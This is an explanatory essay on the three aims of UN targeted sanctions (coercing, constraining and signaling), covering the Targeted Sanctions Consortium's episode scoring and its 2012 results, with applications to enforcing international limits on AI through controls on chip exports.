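# Coercing, constraining and signaling: three aims of targeted sanctions and their bearing on AI enforcement

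## Targeted sanctions and the question of what they are for

Sanctions are restrictions, such as a ban on weapons sales or a freeze on bank accounts, that one party (the sender) places on another (the target) for political ends. A sender may be a government, a regional body like the European Union, or the United Nations. Targets include states, rebel armies, companies and individual generals. Comprehensive sanctions cut off nearly all trade with a country. Targeted sanctions restrict chosen people, firms, goods or sectors and are meant to leave the rest of the economy alone.

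Targeted sanctions can be meant to coerce a target into doing something, to constrain it by limiting what it is able to do, or to signal that it has broken a norm. Most people think of coercion. A sender's aim affects how one should judge the sanctions and how long the countries imposing them have to maintain them. It also matters for artificial intelligence, because any international agreement to limit AI would need some way to respond to states and companies that break it.

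### The Security Council's power to bind

A government acting alone can close only its own markets and banks to a target, whereas the UN Security Council can oblige other countries to close theirs. Article 41, in the UN Charter's chapter on threats to international peace (Chapter VII), lets the Council order measures short of armed force. *UN Sanctions* (2013), a guide by Security Council Report, points out that the article never uses the word "sanctions". The article gives examples, including breaking off trade, transport, telecommunications and diplomatic relations, but does not limit the Council to them. The drafters had learned from the League of Nations, whose Covenant prescribed one response (a complete economic and diplomatic break) to one offense (war between states) and put no central body in charge of the decision.

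Sanctions under Chapter VII of the UN Charter are the only international sanctions that bind every state. *Thinking about United Nations targeted sanctions* (2016), the opening chapter of an academic book on the subject, calls this crucial because other countries and their companies otherwise weaken the sanctions that one government or region imposes.

Rhodesia is the classic example. In November 1965 the white-minority government of Ian Smith declared the British colony independent, and the Council called on states to break off relations but did not yet require them to. *On the Effects of International Economic Sanctions* (Galtung, 1967) printed estimates that in early 1966 the export sanctions were 70 percent effective in West Germany, 45 percent in the United States, and zero in South Africa and the Portuguese territories. The sanctions became mandatory later that year. Britain's prime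 minister, Harold Wilson, had said that Rhodesia would capitulate within "weeks", but Smith held on for 14 years, as Wallensteen recalled in *A Century of Economic Sanctions* (2000).

So legal force alone is not enough. The Security Council also cannot impose sanctions if any of its five permanent members casts a veto, which has largely shielded the great powers from UN sanctions. China and the United States, the two leading countries in AI, both have a veto.

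### From whole economies to chosen targets

During the Cold War, the Council imposed sanctions only on Rhodesia and South Africa. In August 1990, it responded to Iraq's invasion of Kuwait by embargoing nearly all trade with Iraq. After the 1991 war, it kept the embargo to make Iraq accept weapons inspections. The humanitarian consequences were devastating, and *Thinking about United Nations targeted sanctions* describes them as the debacle that turned the Council toward targeted sanctions. The Council still imposed comprehensive sanctions on the former Yugoslavia in 1992 and on Haiti in 1994, but has imposed none since. In 1995, its permanent members jointly said that future sanctions should minimize unintended harm to the most vulnerable people in the target country. The embargo on Iraq ended only in 2003, according to the United Nations University's *UN Targeted Sanctions*.

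The other motive was precision, since a trade embargo mostly harms people who have no say in the policy that provoked it. By the late 1990s diplomats were speaking of "smart sanctions", by analogy with smart weapons. One example, described by Wallensteen, is the sanctions on UNITA, an Angolan rebel movement that was not keeping to its peace agreements. The Council banned deliveries of oil and arms to UNITA in 1993, later restricted the travel of its officials and their families, and in 1998 froze its funds and banned its diamond trade.

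The Targeted Sanctions Consortium's *Designing United Nations Targeted Sanctions* (2012) sorts such measures into six types and ranks them by how well they discriminate, meaning how few bystanders they touch. From the most discriminating to the least:

1. Individual sanctions freeze the assets of named people or organizations, or bar the people from traveling.
2. Diplomatic sanctions restrict a government's envoys or suspend it from international organizations, so they touch only one part of the state.
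3. Arms embargoes stop the supply of weapons, and sometimes of "dual-use" goods, which have civilian uses but could also go into a weapons program. The effects fall mainly on fighting forces.
4. Commodity sanctions block trade in a particular product, such as diamonds or timber, and tend to hurt the regions that produce it.
5. Transport sanctions keep the target's ships or aircraft out of foreign ports and airports, which can affect much of the population.
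6. Core economic sector sanctions hit oil or finance, on which nearly everyone depends.

Beyond the sixth type lie comprehensive sanctions, which do not discriminate at all.

The ranking is based on how measures affect bystanders, so a measure can rank well while barely affecting its target. Wallensteen observed that travel bans and account freezes work only on leaders who need foreign travel and foreign banks. Saddam Hussein needed neither, and he benefited somewhat politically from being shunned by the West.

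Targeted sanctions can also affect people who are not their targets. Private firms carry out many of these sanctions, and a bank that cannot tell whether a payment might benefit a sanctioned person may refuse all business with the country. The United Nations University describes this practice as increasingly common. *Political Effectiveness, Negative Externalities, and the Ethics of Economic Sanctions* (2019) argues that targeted sanctions, like conventional ones, often miss their stated objectives, and that they harm opposition groups and marginalized people while the elite stays insulated.

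### The naive theory

The old embargoes were based on the idea that cutting off trade would hurt the target's economy, the hardship would put pressure on its leaders, and the leaders would change their policy. On this view, more economic pain brings more political change. Johan Galtung, a Norwegian sociologist and a founder of peace research, called this the "naive theory" in his 1967 article and did not think it was correct.

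Galtung's evidence came from Rhodesia, mostly from observation and informal interviews in January 1966, two months after the declaration of independence. He found people adjusting to the sanctions. Shop posters in Salisbury, the capital, showed uniformed Rhodesians tightening their belts, and newspapers ran a photograph of Smith on a bicycle. Oil, whose loss was supposed to hurt most, supplied only 27 percent of the country's energy, and coal and hydroelectric power supplied the rest. The pressure may have helped Smith politically. His white opponents were largely bankers, industrialists, lawyers and teachers, and Galtung reasoned that they lost standing to the farmers, who would have to keep the population fed.

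Two months of one crisis is little evidence for a general theory, and Galtung admitted that writing about unfinished sanctions might seem "preposterous". The next 14 years fit his view better than Wilson's. Gerald Schneider, a political scientist who compared sanctions from 1949 to 2023, suggests that the limited success of Cold War sanctions may partly explain Galtung's pessimism. If so, his pessimism is a less reliable guide to later decades.

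The naive theory's assumption that sanctions are meant to coerce the target has survived the criticism. When the Council considers sanctions and people ask whether sanctions work, they nearly always mean whether the target will give in. The Targeted Sanctions Consortium objected that this question takes the purpose of sanctions for granted.

Scholars have often defined sanctions and their success on the same assumption, that sanctions are meant to coerce. In an early study of ten comprehensive embargoes, Wallensteen counted a case as a success only if the target made the changes the sender demanded, and he found two successes. Iacoviello (2025), in *International Economic Sanctions*, still defines sanctions as coercive measures meant to influence a country's behavior. He treats limiting the target's access to other markets and technologies only as an aid to coercion.

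Even on these terms, researchers disagree widely about how often sanctions succeed. Gary Hufbauer and his colleagues, who compiled the best-known database of the period, found success in about a third of their cases. Robert Pape re-examined those cases and counted only five percent as successes. Van Bergeijk (2019), surveying decades of such studies, called it baffling that the debate remained open.

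Other views of the purpose of sanctions existed all along. Galtung himself wrote that sanctions can send a "clear signal" of disapproval, a remark that Nossal (1989) picks up in *International Sanctions as International Punishment*. Nossal argued that governments impose sanctions partly as punishment, because they think a wrongdoer deserves to suffer whether or not anything changes. He also faulted Hufbauer and his co-author Jeffrey Schott for treating a change in behavior as the main test of success. That seems slightly unfair, because the sentence he quotes from their book also counts changes in the target's "capabilities", which comes close to constraint.

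Wallensteen nonetheless made a serious argument for the narrow test. A signal carries weight only if others believe there is force behind it, so sanctions that never change anyone's behavior will not deter the next offender either. This argument is hard to dismiss for signaling but much weaker for constraint, because an army that cannot buy ammunition fires less of it, whatever its commanders think of the sanctions. The effect of a constraint is not always welcome. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Economic Sanctions* notes that the arms embargo on the former Yugoslavia drew wide criticism because it kept Bosnian Muslims from getting the weapons they needed to defend themselves.

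### The Targeted Sanctions Consortium

The Targeted Sanctions Consortium, a group of more than fifty scholars and practitioners, made the first comprehensive attempt to score UN targeted sanctions on each aim separately. Thomas Biersteker of the Graduate Institute in Geneva and Sue Eckert of Brown University ran the project, which began with a workshop in Geneva in October 2009 and continued until 2014 with funding from the governments of Canada, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The Graduate Institute, Geneva's *Targeted Sanctions* describes the database as covering all UN targeted sanctions from 1991 to 2014. It includes 23 country regimes, which the researchers divided into 63 episodes, or periods in which a regime's purposes, targets and measures stayed the same. The consortium's main finding was that UN sanctions coerce much less often than they constrain or signal. The United Kingdom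 is a permanent member of the Security Council, and people who work with sanctions helped design the research. These practitioners presumably knew things that outsiders did not, but they were also evaluating a tool they worked with. The consortium acknowledged that its data rest on "semi-subjective judgments".

### Compute, chips and export controls

A current AI model is essentially a very large set of numbers. Training it means passing huge amounts of data through it and adjusting the numbers a little each time, which takes an enormous amount of simple arithmetic. People in the field call this computing power "compute". An ordinary processor works through a few operations at a time, while specialized AI chips, many of them descended from the graphics processors in gaming computers, perform thousands of multiplications at once and exchange the results quickly. Developers of the most advanced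 models connect many thousands of these chips in data centers and run them for weeks or months, and they need more chips afterwards to run the finished model for users. Software and ideas can cross a border in an email, but chips are physical goods whose shipment a government can stop, and only a few companies can make the best ones.

Governments usually stop one with an export control, a rule that forbids companies to send listed goods, software or technical knowledge to certain countries or buyers without a government license. Writers differ on whether that is a sanction. For Nossal, a sanction is a response to wrongdoing, but a government may control exports simply because a technology is dangerous in anyone's hands. Kilcrease (2026), in *Hit It with Your Best Shot*, a study of twenty cases of American economic pressure, uses the word for any economic measure that puts political pressure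 on a target, including export controls. Kilcrease also includes measures that constrain a country's capabilities with no expectation that its behavior will change. The wider usage is more convenient for AI. In the consortium's ranking, a ban on supplying AI chips to an offender would fit best in the third type, with dual-use goods.

States were denying technology to their rivals long before AI. From 1947 the United States led an embargo on strategic goods to the Soviet Union, outside the UN. Wallensteen cites a 1968 study by Gunnar Adler-Karlsson which concluded that the embargo may have slowed Soviet development, but by no more than half a year. That result is disappointing, but it measures delay, not whether Moscow changed its policy.

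Suppose a group of governments agrees to forbid some AI activity, such as training models above a certain size, and a state or company does it anyway. The group could try to keep chips from the offender so that it cannot continue even if it wants to. Or the group could impose penalties and offer to lift them once the offender stops. Either course would also signal to others that the group is serious about the rule. The record of UN sanctions bears on which of these aims AI enforcement would serve and how long the coalition would have to hold together for each.

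## Three aims defined and told apart

In June 2011 the Security Council imposed the same sanctions on two groups for different reasons. In 1999 it had demanded in Resolution 1267 that the Taliban, who then ruled most of Afghanistan, hand over Osama bin Laden, the founder of al-Qaida. It barred Taliban aircraft from foreign airports and froze Taliban funds. These sanctions were to last until the Taliban complied, which they never did. By early 2002 an American-led invasion had driven the Taliban from power, and the Council kept a single worldwide list of people from the Taliban and al-Qaida, all under the same asset freeze, travel ban and arms embargo.

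By 2011 the Afghan government wanted to negotiate with the Taliban, and a sanctions list that combined them with al-Qaida made that harder. On June 17 the Council split the list in two. Resolution 1988, which covers the Taliban, allowed members to come off the list if they renounced violence, cut ties with al-Qaida and accepted the Afghan constitution. A month later the committee in charge removed 14 former Taliban, including four members of the Afghan government's peace council. Resolution 1989, which covers al-Qaida, contains no such offer to the group. Individuals could still come off that list by showing that they had left al-Qaida, but nobody proposed to negotiate with the group itself.

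Both lists kept the freeze, the travel ban and the arms embargo, so the aim cannot be identified from the measures alone. The Council wanted to change the Taliban's choices and limit what al-Qaida could do. Thomas Biersteker, co-leader of the Targeted Sanctions Consortium, told Canadian parliamentarians in testimony published by openparliament.ca that the counterterrorism sanctions were largely meant to constrain al-Qaida, not to persuade it. The Taliban list remained a bargaining tool. In the Doha agreement of February 2020, the United States promised to seek the removal of Taliban members from the list, though the Taliban took Kabul by force the following year.

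### What each aim requires

The Targeted Sanctions Consortium defines coercion as an attempt to make a target at least partly meet the specific demands in a Council resolution. Constraint denies the target the money, knowledge or materials that a forbidden activity needs, which delays the activity or makes it more expensive. Signaling occurs when the Council and the wider international community clearly state and acknowledge that someone has departed from a norm. Alves dos Reis (2023), in *Essays on Multilateral Sanctions and Conflict Resolution*, adds that coercive sanctions usually carry specific demands and constraining ones carry none. The table applies these definitions to four practical questions.

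| | Coerce | Constrain | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the sender imposes | A cost that it will lift in return for compliance | A shortage of something the activity needs | A public condemnation backed by a penalty |
| Whose decision has to change | The target's | That of suppliers, banks and shippers | That of whoever the message is for |
| What counts as success | The target meets the demand, fully or partly | The activity stops, slows, shrinks or costs more | The audience understands the norm and takes it seriously |
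| What ends the sanction | Compliance | The danger passes, or the sender gives up | The breach ends, or the sender thinks it has made its point |

The last row is the least settled. *Hard Targets* (Herbert and Bird Ruiz-Benitez de Lugo, 2023), a study of sanctions on organized crime, found that sanctions regimes against criminals and corrupt officials are typically open-ended and vague about what would complete them.

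For coercion to work, the target has to know what the sender wants, be able to deliver it, and believe that delivering it will end the pressure. UN targets have not always known what the demand was. Alves dos Reis points out that the Council has not made clear threats to all of them, and that committees add and remove names through an opaque process. Some targets also have too much to lose by complying, because an armed group that gives in may cease to exist. Biersteker and van Bergeijk, in *How and When Do Sanctions Work?*, argue that targets more readily accept a narrow demand, such as holding an election or surrendering a suspect, than a general one like improving human rights. They also expect little from pressure on officials who fear for their lives if they comply, because such officials will gamble that the sanctions fail.

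Coercion works through what the target expects, so a threat can be enough. Biersteker and van Bergeijk mention reports that the prospect of sanctions helped persuade President Saleh of Yemen to step down in 2012 and President Kiir of South Sudan to sign a peace agreement in 2015. A warning doesn't help with constraint. Kustra, who models sanctions as a problem of how a target spends its resources, reasons that when the sender mainly wants to shrink those resources, stating a demand and waiting for an answer only gives the target more time to carry on. Warning can weaken coercive sanctions too, because a target that sees them coming can stockpile goods and find new suppliers.

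A constraint reduces what reaches the target but doesn't take away what it already has. The political scientist Francesco Giumelli, whose work the three-part scheme comes from, warns in *Bringing Effectiveness into the Debate* (2010) that the side planning an attack has probably stocked up on weapons beforehand. An arms embargo can then preserve that side's advantage.

Success is also harder to see with constraint than with coercion, because the evidence is something the target fails to do rather than a visible act such as signing an agreement or withdrawing. Alves dos Reis would therefore measure constraint by the objectives that the target does not achieve, and Giumelli suggests measuring the delay between when something should have happened and when it did. Both measures require an estimate of what the target would have managed without the sanctions. IAI, a research institute in Rome,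 gives the example that the Russian military is arguably fighting less effectively in Ukraine than it otherwise would, though the evidence for such claims is usually too limited to support a much firmer conclusion.

The uncertainty can matter a great deal. *Signal, constrain, and coerce*, an essay from the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, notes that by 2003 sanctions had kept Saddam Hussein from pursuing weapons of mass destruction. But after the September 11 attacks, the United States wanted more certainty than it believed UN inspections could provide, and it invaded Iraq.

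Constraint works without the target's consent, but other people have to refuse the sale or block the payment. According to Herbert and Bird Ruiz-Benitez de Lugo, governments in the campaign against al-Qaida did not generally expect sanctions to change the terrorists' behavior, but had more hope of influencing financiers, who had something to lose. The sanctions constrained the network partly by coercing its financiers.

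### Coercion, brute force and denial

Thomas Schelling, an American economist, drew a similar line in *Arms and Influence* (1966) between brute force, which is taking what you want, and coercion, which is making someone give it to you. An army that seizes a hill does not need the defenders to agree, but an army that threatens to shell a town until they leave needs them to choose to go and to believe that the shelling will stop if they do. Schelling thought that the power to hurt works best when the attacker holds it in reserve, which fits the examples of Saleh and Kiir.

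Constraint resembles brute force without the violence, since it works on what the target can do. But brute force can stop an activity completely, whereas most constraints only slow it down. A target that has to pay three times the old price for ammunition still chooses how much to buy. Constraint burdens the forbidden activity itself, and the sender does not offer to lift that burden in exchange for something else. Coercion involves such an offer, and it can burden anything the target values, including a general's holidays in Paris.

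In *Bombing to Win* (1996), a study of air campaigns, Robert Pape separated coercion by punishment, which hurts civilians so that their government will give in, from coercion by denial, which persuades a government that its military plan will fail. In a denial campaign, an air force bombs supply lines and troops. This looks like constraint, but Pape counted it as coercion only if the enemy decided that going on was pointless and gave up while it could still fight. If the enemy stopped because it had no army left, the attacker had won by brute force.

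Pape's term "denial" can mislead here, because denying an offender computing power is a constraint even if the offender never changes its mind. His idea is still useful for sanctions, because a constraint can lead to coercion by denial. Biersteker and van Bergeijk describe how cutting off a rebel group's money for weapons can shift the military balance and so change the group's view of a negotiated settlement. The sanction constrains the rebels when they buy fewer weapons, and coerces them only if they later decide to negotiate.

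### Earlier lists of aims

James Barber's 1979 article *Economic Sanctions as a Policy Instrument* divides the aims of sanctions into three groups. Primary objectives concern the target's behavior, secondary objectives concern the sender's own standing, including with its voters, and tertiary objectives concern the international system. James Lindsay's *Trade Sanctions as Policy Instruments* (1986) lists five goals: compliance, subversion (removing the target's government), deterrence, international symbolism and domestic symbolism.

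The three aims cover much of this. Compliance is coercion, and both kinds of symbolism are signaling. Deterrence is mostly signaling too, because the sender is showing others what would happen to them if they did the same. But neither list includes constraint as a separate aim, so a sender that only wants to slow a weapons program has to describe this as a weak form of compliance. Subversion fits badly into the newer scheme, because a sender that hopes for a coup is neither making a demand the ruler can meet nor taking away his supplies. One can treat it as coercion of the ruler's supporters, who have to decide to abandon him, but that is a bit of a stretch.

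*European Sanctions Reconsidered*, Guijarro Usobiaga's thesis on EU sanctions, objects that such aims explain why senders use sanctions but not why they punish some violators and spare others with similar or worse records. The objection is correct, but it matters less for judging existing sanctions, which mainly requires knowing what they were for.

### Giumelli's typology and the consortium's version

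Giumelli set out his full scheme in *Coercing, Constraining and Signalling* (2011). He sorts cases by the sanctions' material impact and by whether the target could realistically meet the demands. Those that do the target little direct material harm are signaling sanctions. Those that do real harm are coercive if the demand is feasible, and constraining if it is unfeasible or if there is no demand.

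His later chapter, *The purposes of targeted sanctions* (2016), separates a sanction's purpose from its objective. The objective is the broad policy goal, such as ending a civil war, and the purpose is how the sanction is supposed to influence the target. By the consortium's count in 2012, 55 percent of UN targeted sanctions dealt with armed conflict, 18 percent with terrorism, 12 percent with restoring elected governments and 11 percent with nuclear proliferation. None of these objectives determines the purpose. A sender can fight proliferation by pressing a government to give up its centrifuges, blocking the sale of parts, or condemning the program so that others do not start one.

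E-IR, an online international relations publication, connects Giumelli's work with social theorist Steven Lukes's dimensions of power. The parallel is loose but helpful. A powerful actor can get someone to do what they otherwise would not, narrow their options, or shape what they and others want.

In his 2010 article, Giumelli used this typology to classify the 22 sanctions that the EU had imposed on its own authority between the end of the Cold War and 2008. Only three were coercive, while eight were constraining and 11 were signals. One of the three coercive cases was directed at the United States, to protect European companies from the Helms-Burton Act, an American law against foreign business dealings in Cuba. If he is right, most of these sanctions were not serious attempts to change the target's mind.

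Assigning each case a single aim is awkward, though, and Giumelli acknowledges that the same sanctions can serve all three aims to different degrees at different times. He classifies Zimbabwe and Iran as cases of constraint. Yet his evidence that both were at least partly successful is a power-sharing agreement in Zimbabwe and street protests in Tehran, neither of which shows that the target had fewer resources of any kind. The power-sharing agreement looks much more like a result of coercion, and he seems to have returned to the old test of whether the target changed its behavior.

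The consortium built on Giumelli's typology but let one episode serve several aims. This suits the Council's practice, since the same sanctions can address a rebel faction, its main backers and the public in the countries that impose them. The change affects signaling most. In Giumelli's scheme, signaling sanctions are those that do little material damage. The consortium found that all 56 episodes it had coded by 2012 signaled at least one norm, including those that did heavy damage. Some signaled several. Sanctions over a civil war, for example, might also condemn the use of child soldiers or support the authority of a regional organization.

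If sanctions can have several aims, a government whose demands fail can claim that it only ever wanted to send a message. Researchers therefore need evidence of the aim that does not depend on the outcome. The consortium's method, as Biersteker explained it to the Canadian parliamentarians, starts from what the Council or its leading members said at the time. This is sensible but not foolproof. Biersteker and van Bergeijk describe how diplomats use "constructive ambiguity" to get a resolution passed, writing phrases that each government can read in its own way. A researcher who infers the aim from such a text has to choose between readings that the diplomats deliberately left open.

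### What a signal tells, and to whom

A signal succeeds only if somebody learns something from it, unlike venting, which needs no audience. Galtung used the word "expressive" for both, which may have contributed to how easy it is to dismiss signaling as sanctions that do nothing. As Nossal points out, in 1959 Galtung used the word for behavior that releases the tension of a conflict, with little regard for settling it. In his Rhodesia article he used it for the "clear signal" of disapproval.

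Signaling sanctions can have at least four audiences. The first is the target, which may learn that the sender cares more than it had assumed. Giumelli accepts that this can change the target's behavior, as long as the change does not come from material loss. The second is anyone who might imitate the target. IAI suggests that China may have drawn lessons about Taiwan from the Western response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, but admits that such effects are hard to measure. The third is allies, who may need reassurance. According to Biersteker and van Bergeijk, the EU's sanctions on Iran helped keep allies from escalating the conflict and using military force. The fourth, which Barber stressed, is the government's own voters, whom it may want to show that it is doing something.

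A sanction can show that a government cares about a norm in a way that a statement cannot, because a government that hardly cares can make the same speech just as easily as one that cares deeply. Suppose a trade ban costs the sender a billion dollars a year. A government that values the norm at less than that will not impose the ban, so an observer who sees it can conclude that the sender values the norm, or at least being seen to defend it, at more than a billion dollars a year. Biersteker and van Bergeijk make this point when they note that the sender imposes costs on its own constituents as well as on the target.

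In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon distinguished sinking costs from tying hands. A government that imposes sanctions can do both. It sinks costs when it pays up front for something it cannot recover, such as the profits its exporters lose under a trade ban. It ties its hands when it ensures that it will suffer if it later backs down, for instance by promising its voters that the ban will stay until the offender withdraws.

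This reasoning is a problem for targeted sanctions, because many measures designed to spare bystanders also require little sacrifice from the sender. The EU gives up little by refusing a visa to a foreign minister, for example. In Giumelli's data, the EU used travel bans and arms embargoes 14 times each, asset freezes ten times, and boycotts of goods or services seven times. He suggests that the more popular measures look "softer", which probably also makes them weaker signals. What a sanction communicates also depends on what else the sender could have done. Giumelli reports a common criticism that when a government presents sanctions as its alternative to sending troops, it shows everyone that it did not consider the crisis worth troops.

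Biersteker and van Bergeijk distinguish two ways the message can affect a target, shame and stigma. Most targets feel no shame, because they do not share the norm they have broken. Stigma requires only that people around them take the listing seriously. Some of the men the Council listed for financing terrorism considered their cause just and felt no shame, but their neighbors shunned them. Stigma can fail among people who admire defiance, as Saddam Hussein's small political gains from Western hostility showed.

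Signaling can interfere with the other aims. The consortium found that arguments inside the Council about which norm to invoke had sometimes damaged the design of the sanctions. Governments that disliked the norm were also less eager to implement the measures. Constraining a target requires as many countries as possible to close their markets, so a sender that invokes a contested norm may make its message clearer but weaken the embargo.

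### Hard cases

An asset freeze often coerces and constrains at once. According to Giumelli, it makes life unpleasant for the owner, who may comply to get the money back, and it slows whatever the money was paying for. Sometimes the effects fall on different people. Biersteker and van Bergeijk give the example of a freeze that presses an individual to stop financing terrorism and also keeps a group from carrying out attacks. If the financier refuses, the coercion has failed, but the group is still short of money.

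Constraint and coercion are harder to tell apart when the owner and the operation are the same, as with a militia leader whose bank account also funds his militia. A freeze on that account has to be judged separately on each aim. It has constrained him if his fighters go home because he cannot pay them, and coerced him if he signs a ceasefire to regain the use of his villa. If he signs because he cannot pay his fighters and expects to lose, it has done both, which is the sanctions version of Pape's coercion by denial.

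Suppose several governments stop selling fuel to an army and promise to resume once it returns to its barracks. The promise makes this coercion, even though the shortage also constrains the army in the meantime. But the two aims conflict. Governments that fear the army will not want to refuel it, and generals who suspect this have little reason to comply. A ban on AI chips with an offer to resume sales would have the same problem. The aims are easier to combine if compliance makes the restored supply harmless, for example because inspectors can check how the recipient uses it. Otherwise the governments have to choose between getting the army to comply and keeping it short of fuel.

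The last kind of case is a cut-off with a stated demand that nobody expects the target to meet, such as a demand that a dictator resign. Under Giumelli's rule this is a constraint, whatever aim the resolution states. Biersteker and van Bergeijk agree that constraint can be the sensible goal when a target is very unlikely to give up power or a revolutionary cause. But feasibility is easiest to judge afterwards, when every demand the target refused looks hopeless. An analyst who relied on hindsight could reclassify failed coercion as constraint, which would raise coercion's recorded success rate even though no more targets had given in.

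Libya shows how easy this mistake is to make. In 1992 the Council imposed sanctions to make Muammar Gaddafi's government surrender two men accused of bombing an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. Libya refused for seven years, and an observer in 1997 might well have thought the demand unfeasible. Libya handed the men over in 1999, after a diplomatic breakthrough that Biersteker and van Bergeijk attribute to a promise to suspend the sanctions. A better guide than the length of the refusal is whether the senders spelled out their terms, kept talking and offered credible relief in the meantime. The Council did this for the Taliban in 2011 but not for al-Qaida.

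## How the consortium scored UN sanctions and what it found

The Targeted Sanctions Consortium divided each country's sanctions into episodes and scored each episode separately on coercion, constraint and signaling. A single score for Somalia, for example, would have mixed several different policies. By 2012 the Security Council had kept sanctions on the country for twenty years, but it had changed their purpose and the original targets no longer mattered. Sixteen research teams on four continents wrote case studies to a common template. The consortium turned these into a database with more than 280 variables per episode, many of them yes-or-no entries such as whether the Council had banned diamond exports.

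### Episodes and aims

Under the Targeted Sanctions Consortium's codebook, a new episode starts when the Council changes the type, target or purpose of its sanctions, or when enforcement changes significantly. A dramatic event on the ground can also start one, though researchers generally waited for a new Council resolution. They left out periods of comprehensive sanctions.

The last episode of the sanctions on UNITA, the Angolan rebel movement, began in January 1999 with hardly any new measures, but enforcement changed. Robert Fowler, Canada's ambassador to the UN, took over the sanctions committee and set up expert panels to trace UNITA's weapons and money. The experts publicly named neighboring heads of state who were undermining the sanctions. The Targeted Sanctions Consortium gave this episode its top outcome score for signaling. A single grade for all nine years of sanctions on UNITA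 would have made that result hard to see.

Episodes vary widely in length. One in Liberia lasted about seven months in 2003, the last one in Angola 47 months, and the last one in Rwanda more than 12 years. The consortium's percentages count each episode once, whatever its length, so the success rates don't measure how many years of sanctions succeeded.

Researchers identified the aims of each episode by looking first at the Council's resolutions. They recorded coercion as an aim if the text contained a specific demand, for instance that a group stop doing something or join peace talks. For constraint, they also looked at the design of the sanctions, because a ban on the diamonds that pay for a rebel army's weapons suggests an attempt to constrain that army even if the resolution doesn't include this aim. For signaling, they looked at the wording, the choice of targets and the norms involved.

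An episode could have all three aims, but researchers also picked a principal one. Biersteker (2015), in *UN sanctions and peace negotiations*, reports that coercion was the primary purpose of nearly 60 percent of the resolutions. Coercion is also the aim the Council most often fails to achieve.

### The outcome score

Researchers then scored how far the Council had achieved each aim, from 1 to 5. The table paraphrases the codebook.

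| Score | Coercion | Constraint | Signaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The target ignores the resolution or barely changes its behavior | The target experiences no discernible constraint | The Council articulates no norm, the target suffers no stigma, or it clearly gains legitimacy |
| 2 | The target joins talks or a process, which could lead to a settlement or could be stalling | The target can manage the extra cost, and the sanctions are mostly a nuisance | The Council articulates the norm poorly, and there is little evidence of stigma |
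| 3 | The target makes significant concessions | Costs rise slightly: the target reroutes trade, or delays the forbidden activity or does it less often | The Council articulates the norm, and the target suffers some stigma |
| 4 | The target meets most of the demands or comes close to their core, though perhaps on different terms | Costs rise, the target makes minor changes of strategy, and it may be in financial or practical difficulty | The Council articulates the norm, and the target suffers strong stigma |
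| 5 | The target meets all the main demands | Costs rise significantly, the target changes its strategy, and it is in financial or practical difficulty | The Council articulates the norm clearly, and the target is fully stigmatized or isolated |

For signaling, the consortium treated the international community as the main audience and noted that the scores would differ for other audiences. Separately, a 4 for constraint may be easier or harder to earn than a 4 for coercion.

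### The contribution score

A good outcome may have little to do with UN sanctions, because the UN has never used them alone. According to Biersteker, diplomacy accompanied them in 97 percent of episodes, sanctions by regional organizations in 77 percent, peacekeepers in 59 percent and military force in 55 percent. Researchers therefore gave each aim a second score, for how much the UN sanctions had to do with the outcome:

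- 0: The sanctions backfired, so that the target grew stronger or did more of what the Council had forbidden.
- 1: The sanctions made no discernible contribution.
- 2: They made a minor contribution, and other measures appear to have mattered most.
- 3: They made a modest contribution by reinforcing other measures.
- 4: They made a major contribution. They seem to have been necessary but not sufficient, or the target acknowledged their effect to some extent.
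- 5: They were the single most important factor.

To choose a score, researchers listed the other instruments in use at the time, looked for statements by the target about the sanctions, and considered how the sanctions related to their purpose. The Targeted Sanctions Consortium calls this the most difficult part of the analysis. It requires estimating what would have happened if the peacekeepers, diplomats and regional sanctions had been there but the UN sanctions had not.

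Sanctions count as effective for an aim if the outcome score is at least 4 and the contribution score is at least 3. They count as mixed if the outcome score is exactly 3 and the contribution score is at least 3. All others count as ineffective, including cases where the target hardly changed its behavior and cases where the Council got much or all of what it wanted, but mainly for other reasons.

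### Two episodes scored

The third episode of the Libyan sanctions is the Targeted Sanctions Consortium's model case of effective coercion. It began on April 5, 1999, when Libya handed over the two Lockerbie suspects for trial before a Scottish court in the Netherlands, and ended in September 2003, when the UN Security Council lifted the sanctions. The Council wanted Libya to surrender the suspects, compensate the victims' families and renounce terrorism. It also wanted to signal that states must not sponsor terrorism, but it did not aim to constrain Libya.

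Libya did everything on that list, but not on the precise terms of the original resolutions, so the outcome score for coercion is 4 rather than 5. The published summary doesn't include a contribution score, but the consortium classes the episode as effective, so the score must be at least 3. This means the sanctions at least reinforced other measures.

The Council had suspended the sanctions for all 53 months of this episode, leaving only the threat of bringing them back. The handover falls exactly on the boundary between this episode and the previous one, and the seven years of sanctions before it presumably contributed a lot to it. If the researchers had started the new episode a week later, they could have credited the handover to the earlier one.

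The contribution score matters most when someone other than the Council does much of the constraining, as in Côte d'Ivoire in 2010–11. President Laurent Gbagbo lost the November 2010 election but refused to leave office. Five months later his opponents captured him with French military help. Biersteker writes that losing access to central bank accounts was a decisive factor in constraining the regime before its fall.

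The central bank belongs to eight West African countries, and the region's governments, not the UN, cut Gbagbo off. The Security Council did not sanction Gbagbo personally until March 30, 2011, less than two weeks before his capture. A researcher who judged that other measures had mattered most would score the UN's contribution 2, and the UN sanctions would count as ineffective at constraining him, no matter how constrained he was.

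Scores of 2 and 3 are hard to tell apart, though, because sanctions can reinforce other measures even when those measures matter most. A researcher who chose "reinforced" would give a 3, and the same events could then count as a success. Biersteker himself cites the case as an example of sanctions supporting the enforcement of peace agreements.

For Liberia in 2003, the consortium published both scores, giving the outcome a 5 and the contribution of sanctions a 4. The Council had added a timber ban to its arms and diamond embargoes to stop President Charles Taylor from supporting rebels in neighboring countries. Taylor complained that "something as simple as a toothpick cannot be exported from Liberia". The consortium cited Taylor's own acknowledgment in support of its scores, but accepted that diplomacy, changes on the battlefield and the prospect of foreign troops had also helped to constrain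 him. Taylor had a motive to blame foreigners for his troubles, so his complaint is weaker evidence than it looks, though it is still more than researchers have for most targets.

### The preliminary results of 2012

The Targeted Sanctions Consortium published its first results in 2012, from 56 episodes. It called them preliminary.

| Aim (2012 data) | Effective | Mixed | Ineffective | Number effective |
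|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coerce | 13% | 26% | 62% | 6 |
| Constrain | 42% | 15% | 43% | 22 |
| Signal | 43% | 32% | 25% | 24 |

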